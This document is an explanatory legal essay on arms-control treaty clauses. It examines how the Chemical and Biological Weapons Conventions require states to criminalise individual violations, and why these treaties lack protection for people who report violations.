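# Treaty clauses that make violations an individual crime and protect the people who report them

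## How a treaty between states reaches an individual scientist

In arms control treaties, states promise one another not to make, keep or use certain weapons, and governments answer for violations. A few of these treaties also contain a criminalization clause, which obliges each state party (a state bound by the treaty) to make the forbidden activity a crime for individuals under its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has such a clause, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a looser one. Lawyers and disarmament campaigners have proposed adding a reporter-protection clause, which would oblige states to protect anyone who reports a violation from punishment or retaliation. No arms control treaty has one yet, but treaties in other fields already protect informants. Clauses of both kinds also appear in proposed treaties on artificial intelligence.

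Suppose a chemist's employer tells her to make a nerve agent that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. Her government has accepted the convention, but on the ordinary view of treaties it would not bind her. Article 26 in Trans-Lex's text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969), the agreement that codifies how treaties work, makes a treaty binding upon "the parties to it", and the parties are states. If the nerve agent is discovered, other governments can complain to her government but have no claim against her.

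Meselson and Robinson's *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* points out that weapons result from decisions by officials, suppliers, experts or terrorists, yet the chemical and biological conventions deal mainly with the actions of states and address individual responsibility "to only a limited degree".

International law can reach an individual scientist in three ways. A treaty can require states to make violations a crime under national law. It can also require them to try any suspect found on their territory or extradite the person to a state that will. Finally, international law can define the crime itself, so that the scientist is liable regardless of her own country's laws.

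### A duty to pass national criminal law

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on national law to reach individuals. Article VII, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state party to pass criminal laws against anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. Before a chemist can be tried for a violation, a parliament has to write the offence and a prosecutor has to charge it.

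Duties of this sort are common outside arms control. Longobardo (2021), in *The Italian Legislature and International and EU Obligations of Domestic Criminalisation*, gives examples from the trade in endangered species and the financing of terrorism. The United Nations cannot prosecute every terrorist, but it can get states to do so. Longobardo distinguishes duties to criminalise, which bind only the state, from international crimes, which impose obligations directly on individuals.

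Longobardo reads the International Court of Justice as treating the duty to legislate as an obligation of result, which means that a government fulfils it only by getting the offence into national law. If a ministry drafts a good bill and loses the vote, the state has still broken the treaty. But only the state is responsible for that breach. Georg Schwarzenberger, whom Longobardo follows here, argued in 1950 that a state which fails to legislate is responsible for breaking its treaty promise, but that this should not be equated with committing the forbidden act. Italy, for example, went for decades without making torture a crime, although it had accepted a duty to do so. In a country that had neglected the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same way, a prosecutor who wanted to charge the chemist would have to rely on whatever general laws on poisons or explosives happened to fit.

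### A duty to extradite or prosecute

Suppose she makes the agent and then moves abroad. Some treaties oblige the country where she is found to prosecute or extradite her. The idea dates from at least the seventeenth century, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that a state should either punish a guilty person or hand that person over to the state that asks. The International Law Commission's *The obligation to extradite or prosecute (aut dedere aut judicare)* (2014), a report by the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, explains that modern treaties replaced "punish" with "prosecute" because the suspect may be innocent.

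The Commission describes two influential versions of the duty to prosecute or extradite. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949 on the protection of war victims, a state must search for people alleged to have committed the gravest breaches and bring them before its own courts, whatever their nationality. It may instead hand them to another party that has shown there is a case to answer, but it must search and prosecute even if no one requests extradition. Under the Hague Convention of 1970 on aircraft hijacking, by contrast, a state that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite must submit the case to its prosecuting authorities, "without exception whatsoever" and wherever the offence took place. Later treaties against terrorism, torture and corruption adopted this "Hague formula", as did the 1979 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material.

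States have enforced the duty against one another. Belgium took Senegal to the International Court of Justice over Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, who was living in Senegal. In 2012 the Court held that Senegal had to submit his case for prosecution if it did not extradite him.

Such a clause would increase the number of countries in which the chemist could stand trial. Each of those countries would still need national laws that make her conduct an offence and let its courts judge acts committed elsewhere. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, acknowledged in its *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) that the convention does not specify what legal assistance states owe one another. For matters such as extradition, it said, states would use their existing agreements or make arrangements case by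 case.

### A crime under international law itself

The third possibility dates in its modern form from the trial of the German leaders at Nuremberg after the Second World War. Their lawyers argued that international law concerned sovereign states and provided no punishment for individuals, and that no statute had defined aggressive war as a crime, set a penalty for it or given a court power to try it. The International Military Tribunal (1946) rejected both arguments. "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", the judges wrote, and only punishing individuals could enforce that law. They answered the second argument by citing the Hague Convention of 1907, which banned poisoned weapons and the cruel treatment of prisoners without calling either a crime, fixing a sentence or creating a court. Military tribunals had still punished people for violating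 those rules.

The tribunal also held that official position gave no immunity, and that individuals had international duties that came before obedience to their own state. The International Law Commission later turned the judgment into seven principles. The second, as given in the Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law*, is that a person is still responsible for an international crime even if national law sets no penalty for it. So if what the chemist did counted as an international crime, she would be responsible for it even if her parliament had never set a penalty.

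A treaty between states mostly does not reach an individual scientist. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) recounts how the Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, supplied language that helped make such use a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. That crime does not cover making a nerve agent in a laboratory in peacetime. In *Prosecuting Offenses Against the Law of Nations in the United States*, Van Der Vyver argues that states cannot make this an international crime for everyone simply by writing a treaty, because a treaty cannot by itself make private citizens criminally liable. He argues that customary international law (rules that grow out of the settled practice of states) can.

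One of the later American tribunals at Nuremberg called it "a fallacy of no small proportion" to suppose that international obligations apply only to states. But judges there also worried about how far down an organisation individual liability should run. The tribunal that acquitted the directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben of waging aggressive war warned that, on too broad a reading of that crime, "the entire manpower of Germany" might have to answer for it, with the possibility of "mass punishments" (the Mazal Library reproduces both passages). The warning has less force for a nerve agent, because a chemist who synthesises a banned compound usually knows what it is, while a factory hand may contribute to a policy of aggressive war without knowing much about it.

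### Why most countries need a statute

Whether a judge can apply a treaty to a scientist in her own country without a national statute depends on how the country's constitution treats international law. In monist systems, national and international law form a single body, and a treaty becomes part of the law of the land once the state ratifies it. *Taking the Law Seriously* (Weiss, 2011) classifies France and the Netherlands as monist. In dualist systems, such as the United Kingdom, a treaty has no domestic force until the legislature acts. The United States is a hybrid. Its Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw) that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing".

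Even where a treaty can apply directly, it is hard to base a criminal charge on it. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *Self-executing treaties* gives two conditions for direct application: the treaty must specifically target the persons who are to have the right or duty, and the rule must be precise enough to need no further national measures. A clause in which "each State Party" undertakes never to produce a weapon meets neither condition, because it addresses the state and specifies no penalty. A conviction based on such a clause would conflict with the principle, invoked by the Nuremberg defendants, that there can be no crime and no punishment without an existing law.

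The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs likewise concludes in its *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* that every state party, including monist states, has to adopt national measures because the convention prescribes no penalties. The OPCW survey found that some monist states might be able to implement the chemical convention with their existing penal codes, but that most jurisdictions would need specific legislation on prohibitions, penalties and acts committed abroad.

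American law goes further in criminal cases. According to Dodge (2013), in *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, the general rule is that even a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime. In 1793 the government prosecuted a man named Henfield for violating American treaties, without any statute behind the charge. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed a statute the following year. The lawyer Marty Lederman replied to Dodge that no Supreme Court decision establishes the rule. Dodge himself notes that some countries have given the Chemical Weapons Convention direct effect even in criminal law.

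Weiss, who helped draft a model treaty banning nuclear weapons, thought that requiring every party to legislate might go "too far", since monist states should not need to and the extra step could cause delay. He may be right about the treaty's general obligations, but the evidence from the two conventions points the other way on punishing individuals. A drafter who wants the treaty to apply to individual chemists should assume that most countries will need a statute that defines the offence and sets a penalty.

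### What each kind of clause does

Once that statute exists, the chemist and her manager risk prison, where before the worst outcome was a diplomatic protest to their government. She also has a ground for refusing that her employer cannot easily dismiss, because she is being told to commit a crime. Even with the statute in place, if she refuses and keeps quiet, the manager can give the job to a colleague, and neither the police nor international inspectors will hear of it.

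A reporter-protection clause addresses that silence by making it safer for the people best placed to see violations to report them. Disarmament specialists call this approach to checking compliance societal verification. In 1997, lawyers, doctors and scientists released a model nuclear treaty that Weiss had helped to draft. It provides for both the criminal prosecution of violators and "citizen and non-governmental reporting and protection", which Weiss describes as new to disarmament practice.

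Each clause is weak without the other. Imagine that the chemist's country adopts a law obliging her to report banned work, but that her laboratory is a classified site. The telephone call that fulfils her duty is then also a secrecy offence, for which she could go to prison. Other governments could invoke Article 27 of the Vienna Convention against hers, because it forbids a state to excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its internal law, including secrecy law. But in a dualist country she could not rely on that article at her own trial, so the treaty would have to make her government change the secrecy law itself. Protecting her is also not enough if making the agent is not a crime in her country, because the police may then have nothing to investigate when she reports a private company.

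Criminal liability can also discourage the reports that a treaty needs. The person who knows most about a banned programme has often taken part in it, and a chemist who made the first batch before she understood its purpose has a good reason to stay silent. The model nuclear treaty would let its international agency exempt from prosecution anyone who admits a violation before the agency notifies them of it. Weiss was uneasy about this clause in his own draft because it would give the agency the powers of a prosecutor or even a judge.

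### When the government is the violator

So far the chemist has worked for a company in a country whose government intends to comply with the treaty. The same laws operate very differently if she works for the defence ministry and the nerve agent is a state project. The prosecutors who could charge her with making the agent or with revealing it answer to the government that ordered it. Weiss quotes Jonathan Swift's remark that laws are like cobwebs, which catch small flies but let wasps and hornets through. A government that runs such a project has little reason to punish scientists for work it pays them to do, but strong reason to punish anyone who reveals it.

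Foreign courts can help only a little. A duty to extradite or prosecute takes effect when the scientist travels abroad, and a government can keep the staff of a secret programme at home. The foreign court would also have to decide, in effect, whether another state had run an illegal weapons programme. The International Law Commission faced a similar problem with its 1996 draft code of international crimes, and exempted aggression from the duty to extradite or prosecute. It reasoned that a national court ruling on another state's aggression would violate the principle that equals have no authority over one another, and would endanger relations between states. Trying one scientist is a smaller matter than judging a war, but the same objection would surely come up.

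The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried individuals under a charter that it traced to the legislative power of the countries to which Germany had surrendered unconditionally. A treaty cannot create those conditions. Lawyers and scientists at the Harvard Sussex Program later drafted a convention on chemical and biological weapons that would make offenders punishable "regardless of whether they act under or outside of state authority". That wording would deny a scientist the excuse that she acted for her state, but someone would still have to arrest her.

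Protecting a whistleblower inside a state programme is harder than punishing an offender. Prosecutors can wait until the government changes or the offender travels abroad. A whistleblower needs protection as soon as she speaks, and the state that owes it to her is the one she has just exposed. Some drafters have therefore looked for protection outside her own country, even proposing a right to asylum.

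## The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to enact penal law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the activities it prohibits an offence at home, apply that law to its nationals abroad, and help other parties deal with offenders. The convention entered into force in 1997, and by July 2025, 150 of its 193 parties had reported penalties for violating its main prohibitions.

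### What Article VII requires

Article VII leaves the form of the law to each country, which must adopt the necessary measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes". *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), records that some states passed one comprehensive act, others amended existing laws, and others took the whole text of the convention into national law.

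Under subparagraph 1(a), the core of the duty, a state party must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (a chemist and her company, respectively) from doing what the convention forbids, and must enact penal legislation on it. The prohibition must apply to citizens and foreigners anywhere on the state's territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction, such as a ship that flies its flag.

The subparagraph refers to "any activity prohibited to a State Party" instead of listing offences, so legislators have to find them in Article I. In that article, states promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, never to make military preparations to use them, and never to help or encourage anyone else to do so. They also promise not to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. In 1996 the body that prepared for the OPCW's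 creation issued a model law that copied much of this list almost word for word. Its drafters added "own" and "possess" to give states effective sanctions against terrorist attacks.

Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon under the convention depends on its intended use. The definition covers every toxic chemical except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A laboratory that tests gas masks, for example, may hold a small amount of sarin. To convict a chemist there, a prosecutor therefore needs evidence of purpose as well as a sample of the compound.

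Subparagraph 1(b) obliges a state not to permit forbidden activity "in any place under its control", which can include foreign land its army occupies. The OPCW note infers from this that the state has a duty to enforce the prohibition, and concludes that enforcement "would certainly mean criminal prosecution" where someone has broken a criminal law. The inference is reasonable, but Article VII, unlike the Hague Convention on hijacking, does not mention prosecution.

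Subparagraph 1(c) requires a state to apply its penal law to its nationals wherever they act. It mentions only natural persons, so a state does not have to cover what its companies do abroad. According to the note, international law universally accepts a state's right to try its nationals for crimes committed abroad, but some countries use this right for only a few crimes. Legislators therefore have to state in the statute that it covers nationals' acts abroad.

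### A national of one state at work in another

Suppose a chemist is a national of state A and makes a nerve agent in state B, and both states are parties. Both must have a law that covers her, B under Article VII(1)(a) because she is on its territory and A under Article VII(1)(c) because she is its national. If B never passed a law, or if its officials are protecting the laboratory, A can still charge her once she comes home. If B never joined the convention, only A has the duty under Article VII, although Security Council Resolution 1540 separately requires every state to have laws against private chemical weapons work.

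Small changes to the facts can take a case outside this duty. If she is a permanent resident of A but holds another country's passport, A need not have a law covering what she does in B. A also need not cover her employer's conduct in B, even if the company is registered in A. If she later moves to state C, where she has never worked and is not a citizen, Article VII does not oblige C to have a law under which it could try her. Sweden closed this gap voluntarily. Its criminal code, as the OPCW quotes it, lets a Swedish court try a crime against the convention wherever it happened and whatever the offender's nationality.

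Suppose A decides to prosecute and needs her laboratory notebooks from B. Article VII(2) obliges states parties to give one another "the appropriate form of legal assistance", and the 1998 note lists nine things a state might request, including tracing a suspect, taking testimony, searching premises and extradition. But states often help only if the conduct is also an offence under their own law, a condition called double criminality. If B never legislated, A's request may fail on that ground, so B's neglect could obstruct the prosecution in A as well as rule one out in B.

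Assistance treaties also usually exclude military offences and sometimes political ones. The director-general thought such exclusions "obviously" inappropriate for chemical weapons, and he was right, since armies are among the more likely users of nerve agents. Where no treaty applies, states send requests through diplomatic channels, which may be too slow for a criminal investigation and cannot compel anyone to testify. He suggested a binding protocol that would list the forms of assistance and limit the grounds for refusing it, but the states parties have not adopted one.

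Extradition is no more certain, since the note acknowledges that states have no generally accepted obligation to extradite. It adds that a state that refuses will be "expected" to bring the suspect before its own courts, but it cites a book by two legal scholars for this because the convention has no such rule.

### Criminal or administrative penalties

The 1998 note also has a sentence that could weaken the whole duty: "Penal legislation may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions." An administrative sanction is a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, that an authority can impose without a criminal trial. One practical reason to allow such sanctions is that in some legal systems a company cannot commit a crime. But on this reading a government could respond to nerve gas production by withdrawing a factory's licence and still claim to have met its obligation.

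The OPCW's note accompanying the model law recommended penalties "severe enough to deter possible violators" and reported that some countries' drafts provided for life imprisonment. Where the 1998 note mentions states that had chosen administrative sanctions, it refers to minor offences. The OPCW's recent reports also describe penal legislation as the means of prosecuting offenders. None of this is a binding interpretation, though, and Article VII sets no minimum penalty.

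The choice matters a good deal for deterrence. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and if the law fines only the company, a chemist loses nothing by obeying her manager. She also has a weaker reason to give for refusing, because she cannot say that he is asking her to risk prison.

Moving abroad would also protect a scientist who faced only administrative penalties, because extradition normally requires an offence that both states punish under criminal law. According to the note, assistance between states is less developed in administrative matters than in civil or criminal ones. The Hague conventions on serving documents and taking evidence abroad do not apply to administrative matters. A treaty drafter who wants scientists to face prison should therefore write "criminal" where Article VII has "penal".

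### The British and American statutes

Britain and the United States both chose heavy criminal penalties. Section 2 of the UK Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids anyone to use, develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, to take part in transferring one, or to make military preparations intending to use one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Section 11 sets the same maximum for building or adapting premises or equipment intending to produce such weapons, so the police can act before a factory has made any. The Act also requires licences for the most dangerous chemicals, with lighter penalties for breaches.

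The American offence, in section 229 of title 18 of the US Code, also covers receiving or owning a chemical weapon and threatening to use one, and it expressly applies to people who assist, induce, attempt or conspire. The wording is so broad that federal prosecutors in *Bond v. United States* used it against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals where a rival would touch them. Under section 229A, a court can impose a fine or imprisonment for any term of years, and if someone dies as a result of the offence, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. In addition to any criminal sentence, the Attorney General can sue under the same section for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires.

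Both laws cover more conduct abroad than Article VII requires. The British Act applies to acts abroad by British nationals and by bodies incorporated in the UK. The American statute covers American nationals abroad and anyone who uses a chemical weapon against an American abroad or against US government property. Neither would cover a foreign chemist who makes an agent in a foreign laboratory and harms no American.

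Both statutes exempt the purposes that the convention permits: peaceful work, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The American statute defines law enforcement to include domestic riot control and executions, and separately exempts pepper spray for self-defence.

The US and British laws differ more in how they treat the state. Section 229 exempts US agencies, and people they authorise, when they hold or transfer chemical weapons awaiting destruction. That exemption lost most of its purpose in 2023, when the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile, and it never covered making new weapons. In Britain the Crown cannot be criminally liable under the Act, but its servants can, so a chemist at a defence laboratory commits the same offence as one in a private firm. But a prosecution under section 2 in England and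 Wales needs the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government who would be very unlikely to give it if that government had ordered the work.

### The long effort to get states to legislate

Few governments acted quickly. By November 1998 the convention had 119 parties, but only 40 had told the OPCW what measures they had taken. Of the texts its staff reviewed, 26 looked comprehensive enough to implement the convention effectively, and only 18 extended the penal law to nationals abroad.

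The first conference to review the convention met in 2003, and that October the states parties agreed on an action plan for Article VII. By then, about a third of them had legislation covering all the key areas. The plan set a target date of November 2005, which many states missed. In 2009 the parties asked the OPCW's staff to report yearly on progress, and in 2013 they replaced the criteria, which they considered obsolete.

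The new criteria, called the "initial measures", are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024) says the state's law must define the convention's terms, control and report on listed chemicals, prohibit the activities the convention forbids, set penalties and apply the penal law abroad. The state also needs a legal basis for issuing regulations and a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The table's figures for 2013, 2024 and 2025 come from the OPCW's *Overview* (2025), and those for the years between 2013 and 2024 come from OPCW (2021) and OPCW (2022).

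| Year | Parties reporting legislation | Covering all initial measures | Covering some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| 2022 | 158 | 122 | 36 | 35 |
| 2024 (31 July) | 164 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| 2025 (31 July) | 166 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

The number of parties with complete legislation rose by 23 in twelve years. It rose by two in the latest year, when the Philippines and Samoa filled the gaps in their laws. At that pace, the other 63 parties would need about three decades to complete their legislation.

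The figures for punishment are higher than the overall ones. In July 2025, 153 parties had reported laws that fully implement the convention's basic prohibitions, and 150 had reported full penalties for breaking them, one more than a year earlier. Fewer parties, 132 by the OPCW's count, have penal law that fully covers acts abroad, and another nine cover them in part. At least 18 states that report full penalties at home therefore have no complete rule for a national who commits the same acts in another country.

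The missing laws are concentrated in certain regions. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe report complete legislation, but only 25 of 52 in Africa do. The OPCW's explanations include elections that replace the officials who understood the subject, poor coordination between ministries, and, in a few countries, a lack of people with the expertise to draft the law. At a forum for English-speaking Caribbean states in October 2023, participants told the OPCW that the law is not a priority because their countries trade little in toxic chemicals and have no large chemical industry. That is understandable, but such a country may attract someone who wants to make a nerve agent where no statute forbids it, and its lack of a law would hinder any foreign prosecutor who needed its help.

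Even a complete law can become outdated when the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals changes. In 2019 the states parties added the Novichok family of nerve agents, which poisoned several people in England in 2018, to that list. The change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had updated their laws or had not needed to, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not made the change or had not told the OPCW about it. Making a Novichok as a weapon still breaks the general prohibition in any country that has one, even if its list is outdated. The delay mainly affects the licensing and trade controls that might reveal such work earlier.

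### What self-reporting cannot show

All these totals rely on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 of the 193 parties answered the OPCW's request for an update, and its staff generally kept the previous year's entry for the rest. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied, so some of them may have passed laws without reporting them, and others may have abandoned drafts that the report still counts. Several governments admitted that they had no full overview of their own relevant laws. Some gave less complete answers than in earlier years, and the OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping.

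The OPCW reviews legislation, and 159 parties have given it the text of some or all of their measures. At least seven of the 166 parties that report having legislation have therefore supplied no text for it to review. The reports' totals do not distinguish countries where the penalty is life imprisonment from those where it is a fine, and they do not count investigations, trials or convictions.

They also don't show whether a government obeys its own law. Russia has complete legislation. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It accused Russian operatives of the 2018 Novichok attack in England, and Russian forces of violating Article I by using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons.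 If the accusations are true, the people responsible committed acts that Russia has told the OPCW it punishes. Sudan also reports complete legislation, and the same British statement calls on it to investigate allegations of chemical weapons use there.

Syria has reported no implementing legislation, and OPCW investigators have attributed several chemical attacks to the forces of its former government. It is hard to argue that a statute would have stopped those attacks. The yearly figures help answer the narrower question of whether a government that wanted to prosecute a private offender would have a law to use.

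### Penal clauses in three other treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, follows the chemical convention closely. Article III applies to natural and legal persons on a state's territory or in places under its control, and to its nationals anywhere in the world. It also imposes the same duty of legal assistance, but it omits the reference to penal legislation. A party must "prohibit" people from carrying out a nuclear explosion, but the treaty does not specify what should happen to someone who does. Since hardly anyone except a government can test a nuclear weapon, the drafters may have seen little need to require criminal penalties.

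The treaties on mines and cluster munitions have shorter clauses that again call for punishment. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 requires each party to prevent and suppress forbidden activity by persons, or on territory, under its jurisdiction or control, and lists "the imposition of penal sanctions" among the measures it must take. "Imposition" is arguably stronger than the chemical convention's "enacting", because a state that passes a penal law but never uses it has not imposed any sanctions. Article 9 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 is nearly identical, and Article 5 of the nuclear ban treaty repeats the formula.

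Neither clause mentions nationals abroad or legal assistance between states. If an engineer from a party to the mine treaty designs mines in a country outside it, her government may or may not regard her as a person "under its jurisdiction" and prosecute her. The chemical convention, by contrast, requires each party's law to cover its nationals abroad. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty allows a party's soldiers and nationals to take part in military operations with states that have not joined and may use the weapons, so the party's national law has to separate that permitted cooperation from the crime of assisting. Of the four treaties, the chemical convention has the best wording for covering specialists who can take their skills to another country.

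### No protection for the person who reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not protect people who report violations. It does not prohibit an employer from dismissing a chemist for contacting the OPCW, or a government from prosecuting her for it. The initial measures do not mention people who report violations either, so the OPCW's tables could still list a country that imprisoned her as having complete legislation.

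The chemist would also have trouble using the convention's procedures. Only a state party can request a challenge inspection, the short-notice visit meant for suspected violations, so she would first have to persuade a foreign government to act on her word. If inspectors did come, they could interview her, but the convention's annex on verification provides for representatives of the inspected state to be present. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that Britain's routine declarations to the OPCW draw on information submitted by industry, universities and government bodies. If her company were making a nerve agent, that information would come from the company itself.

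The convention protects secrets in much more detail. It has an annex on confidentiality, and Article VII(6) requires states to guard what they receive in confidence from the OPCW. By July 2025, 127 parties had reported full provisions to protect confidential information. This protection is reasonable, since inspectors see trade secrets and firms would otherwise resist them. But the priority given to secrecy was already clear in 1998, when the OPCW noted that discussion of how states might jointly prosecute someone had so far dealt with one hypothetical case, in which an inspector or other staff member leaked confidential information.

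The same note says that when one state asks another for a witness's testimony, the two should agree on a guarantee against self-incrimination. This might help the chemist a little, because she could keep silent about her own part in the work, but it would not protect her from the consequences of speaking.

States may add protections for people who report, and the British Act includes a limited one. Someone accused of using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to inform a minister or the police as soon as they reasonably could after first knowing or suspecting what it was. A storeman who finds a chemical weapon and calls the police would be safe from conviction, though not from losing his job. The defence does not cover developing or producing a weapon, so it would not help a chemist charged with making one.

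## The Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975, 22 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, and has no equivalent of that treaty's Article VII. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to enforce that promise at home, without specifying whether violations must be crimes. Governments have since tried to resolve this question through conference declarations, a protocol that they never finished, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all states to have laws against private work on such weapons.

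### The wording of Article IV

According to *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), each state party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" what the convention forbids, which means developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping the banned biological agents, toxins, weapons and equipment. The duty applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

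A duty to "prevent" goes further than the chemical convention's duty to "prohibit". A government that bans anthrax weapons but lets anyone take a culture from a laboratory has prohibited the weapons without preventing them. According to a briefing from the University of Bradford, the European Union reads Article IV as an obligation of result, which a stalled bill would not satisfy.

Article IV does not mention legislation, penalties, or natural and legal persons. It does not mention nationals abroad either, since "anywhere" refers to places the state controls, such as an overseas base. Suppose a microbiologist from state A prepares anthrax as a weapon in state B. The chemical convention would require A to have a law covering a chemist who did the same with a chemical weapon, but Article IV imposes no clear duty to have one covering the microbiologist. A lawyer could argue that she remains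 "under its jurisdiction" because international law lets a state try its own nationals. But the parties have treated nationals abroad as a separate matter, which weakens this argument.

Countries that did pass criminal laws chose very different penalties. *Article X* (Pearson and Sims, 1999) compares two of the earliest laws. Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 allows life imprisonment and an unlimited fine. Belgium's law of 1978 set a prison term of between eight days and one year and capped the fine at 100,000 francs. It also provided for confiscation of the forbidden objects, which the British Act did not mention. Pearson and Sims conclude that both countries fulfilled Article IV. They are right about the text, but the same work could lead to a far longer sentence in Britain than in Belgium.

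### How the review conferences read penal law into it

The parties review the convention at a conference about every five years and agree a final declaration by consensus. *National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) recounts how the declarations on Article IV have grown longer each time. In 1980 Britain, supported by Belgium and Finland, persuaded the first conference to invite states to send their laws to the United Nations. Only about five did so over the next decade, and by 1991 the UN had mislaid the file in New York. That year Jozef Goldblat and Thomas Bernauer reported in a UN research paper that "very few" parties had adopted national measures, and argued that such measures must provide for the "prosecution, trial and punishment of offenders".

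The third conference, also in 1991, went some way towards this. It created a yearly form on which each party answers yes or no to questions about its legislation, regulations and other measures. It also invited each state, on an American initiative, "to consider, if constitutionally possible" and in line with international law, applying its measures to what its nationals do anywhere in the world. The United States and Germany already had laws that covered their nationals abroad. Fewer than twenty states had responded to the form in any way by June 1992, and the 41 returns circulated in May 1996 generally gave little or no information about what the laws were.

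In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also been working on biological weapons. The convention's fourth review conference, in 1996, recognised a need for national measures to "exclude use of biological and toxin weapons in terrorist or criminal activity". After Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use", which is missing from Article IV, the conference also declared that the convention effectively prohibits use.

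The parties chose national measures, "including the enactment of penal legislation", as the first topic for a new series of yearly meetings in 2003. At the seventh BWC Review Conference, in 2011, a committee text included a call for states to adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation".

These declarations carry some legal weight. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. A foreign ministry could therefore cite the declarations as evidence that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include criminal law. But they do not amend the convention, and their wording is weak. "Calling upon" a state to pass a law does not oblige it to do so, and a state invited to consider covering its nationals abroad may decline. A party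 with no penalties would find it hard to claim that it had taken every necessary measure, but one whose criminal law covers only acts on its own territory probably has not broken the convention.

UNODA's guide for governments likewise devotes a whole module to offences, penalties and jurisdiction, but stresses that nothing in the guide adds to the parties' obligations.

### The penal clause in the failed protocol

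A binding rule would have required a new agreement, and from 1995 the parties were negotiating one. Their Ad Hoc Group was drafting a protocol to strengthen the convention, mainly through declarations, visits and investigations. A clause on national measures, Article X, entered the draft at the group's autumn 1997 session, but national implementation was not a priority. According to its report, the group spent one of the session's 29 meetings on national implementation and assistance and 12 on measures to promote compliance.

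Article X closely followed Article VII of the chemical convention, but much of it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. In April 1999 the brackets enclosed the words "including enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity" and the subparagraphs that would have required states to prohibit biological weapons work by anyone on their territory or in places under their control, and by their nationals abroad.

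The penal language had been broader in the draft of July 1998, which Pearson and Sims reproduced in an update to their earlier paper. That draft had a second bracketed reference to penal legislation covering "the obligations under the Protocol", which could have made it a crime to give inspectors a false declaration. The second reference had disappeared by the following spring.

In their 1999 paper, Pearson and Sims argued for removing the remaining brackets. They noted that the chemical convention explicitly required states to enact penal law, so the OPCW could measure each country's performance and draw attention to what was missing. Under Article IV, by contrast, it was still unclear after 25 years whether all parties had done what was necessary. They saw little threat to sovereignty because the clause let each state choose its own penalties. They also warned that leaving out penal law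 would suggest that biological weapons called for a milder approach than chemical ones, although Pearson and Sims thought biological weapons were potentially the greater threat.

These are good arguments, but the paper understated the article's other differences from the chemical convention by calling them "relatively minor". The chemical convention requires states to give each other legal assistance, while the draft said only that they "may" give it if asked. The draft also required each state to prohibit banned activities by its nationals abroad, but not to extend its penal law to them. Even if every bracket had been removed, state A could have banned its microbiologist's work in state B without attaching a penalty, and B could have refused to send A her laboratory records.

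Britain legislated early, but its law also had gaps. According to Pearson and Sims's update, the British government acknowledged in a July 1998 paper that its law on biological weapons was less comprehensive than its Chemical Weapons Act, and saw a strong case for creating equivalent prohibitions.

### Criminal law instead of inspections

The negotiations stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. That November, shortly after letters containing anthrax had killed several Americans, President George W. Bush proposed instead that every party enact strict criminal legislation against biological weapons work, with strong extradition requirements. He also proposed codes of conduct for scientists and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious disease outbreaks, but not routine laboratory visits by international inspectors.

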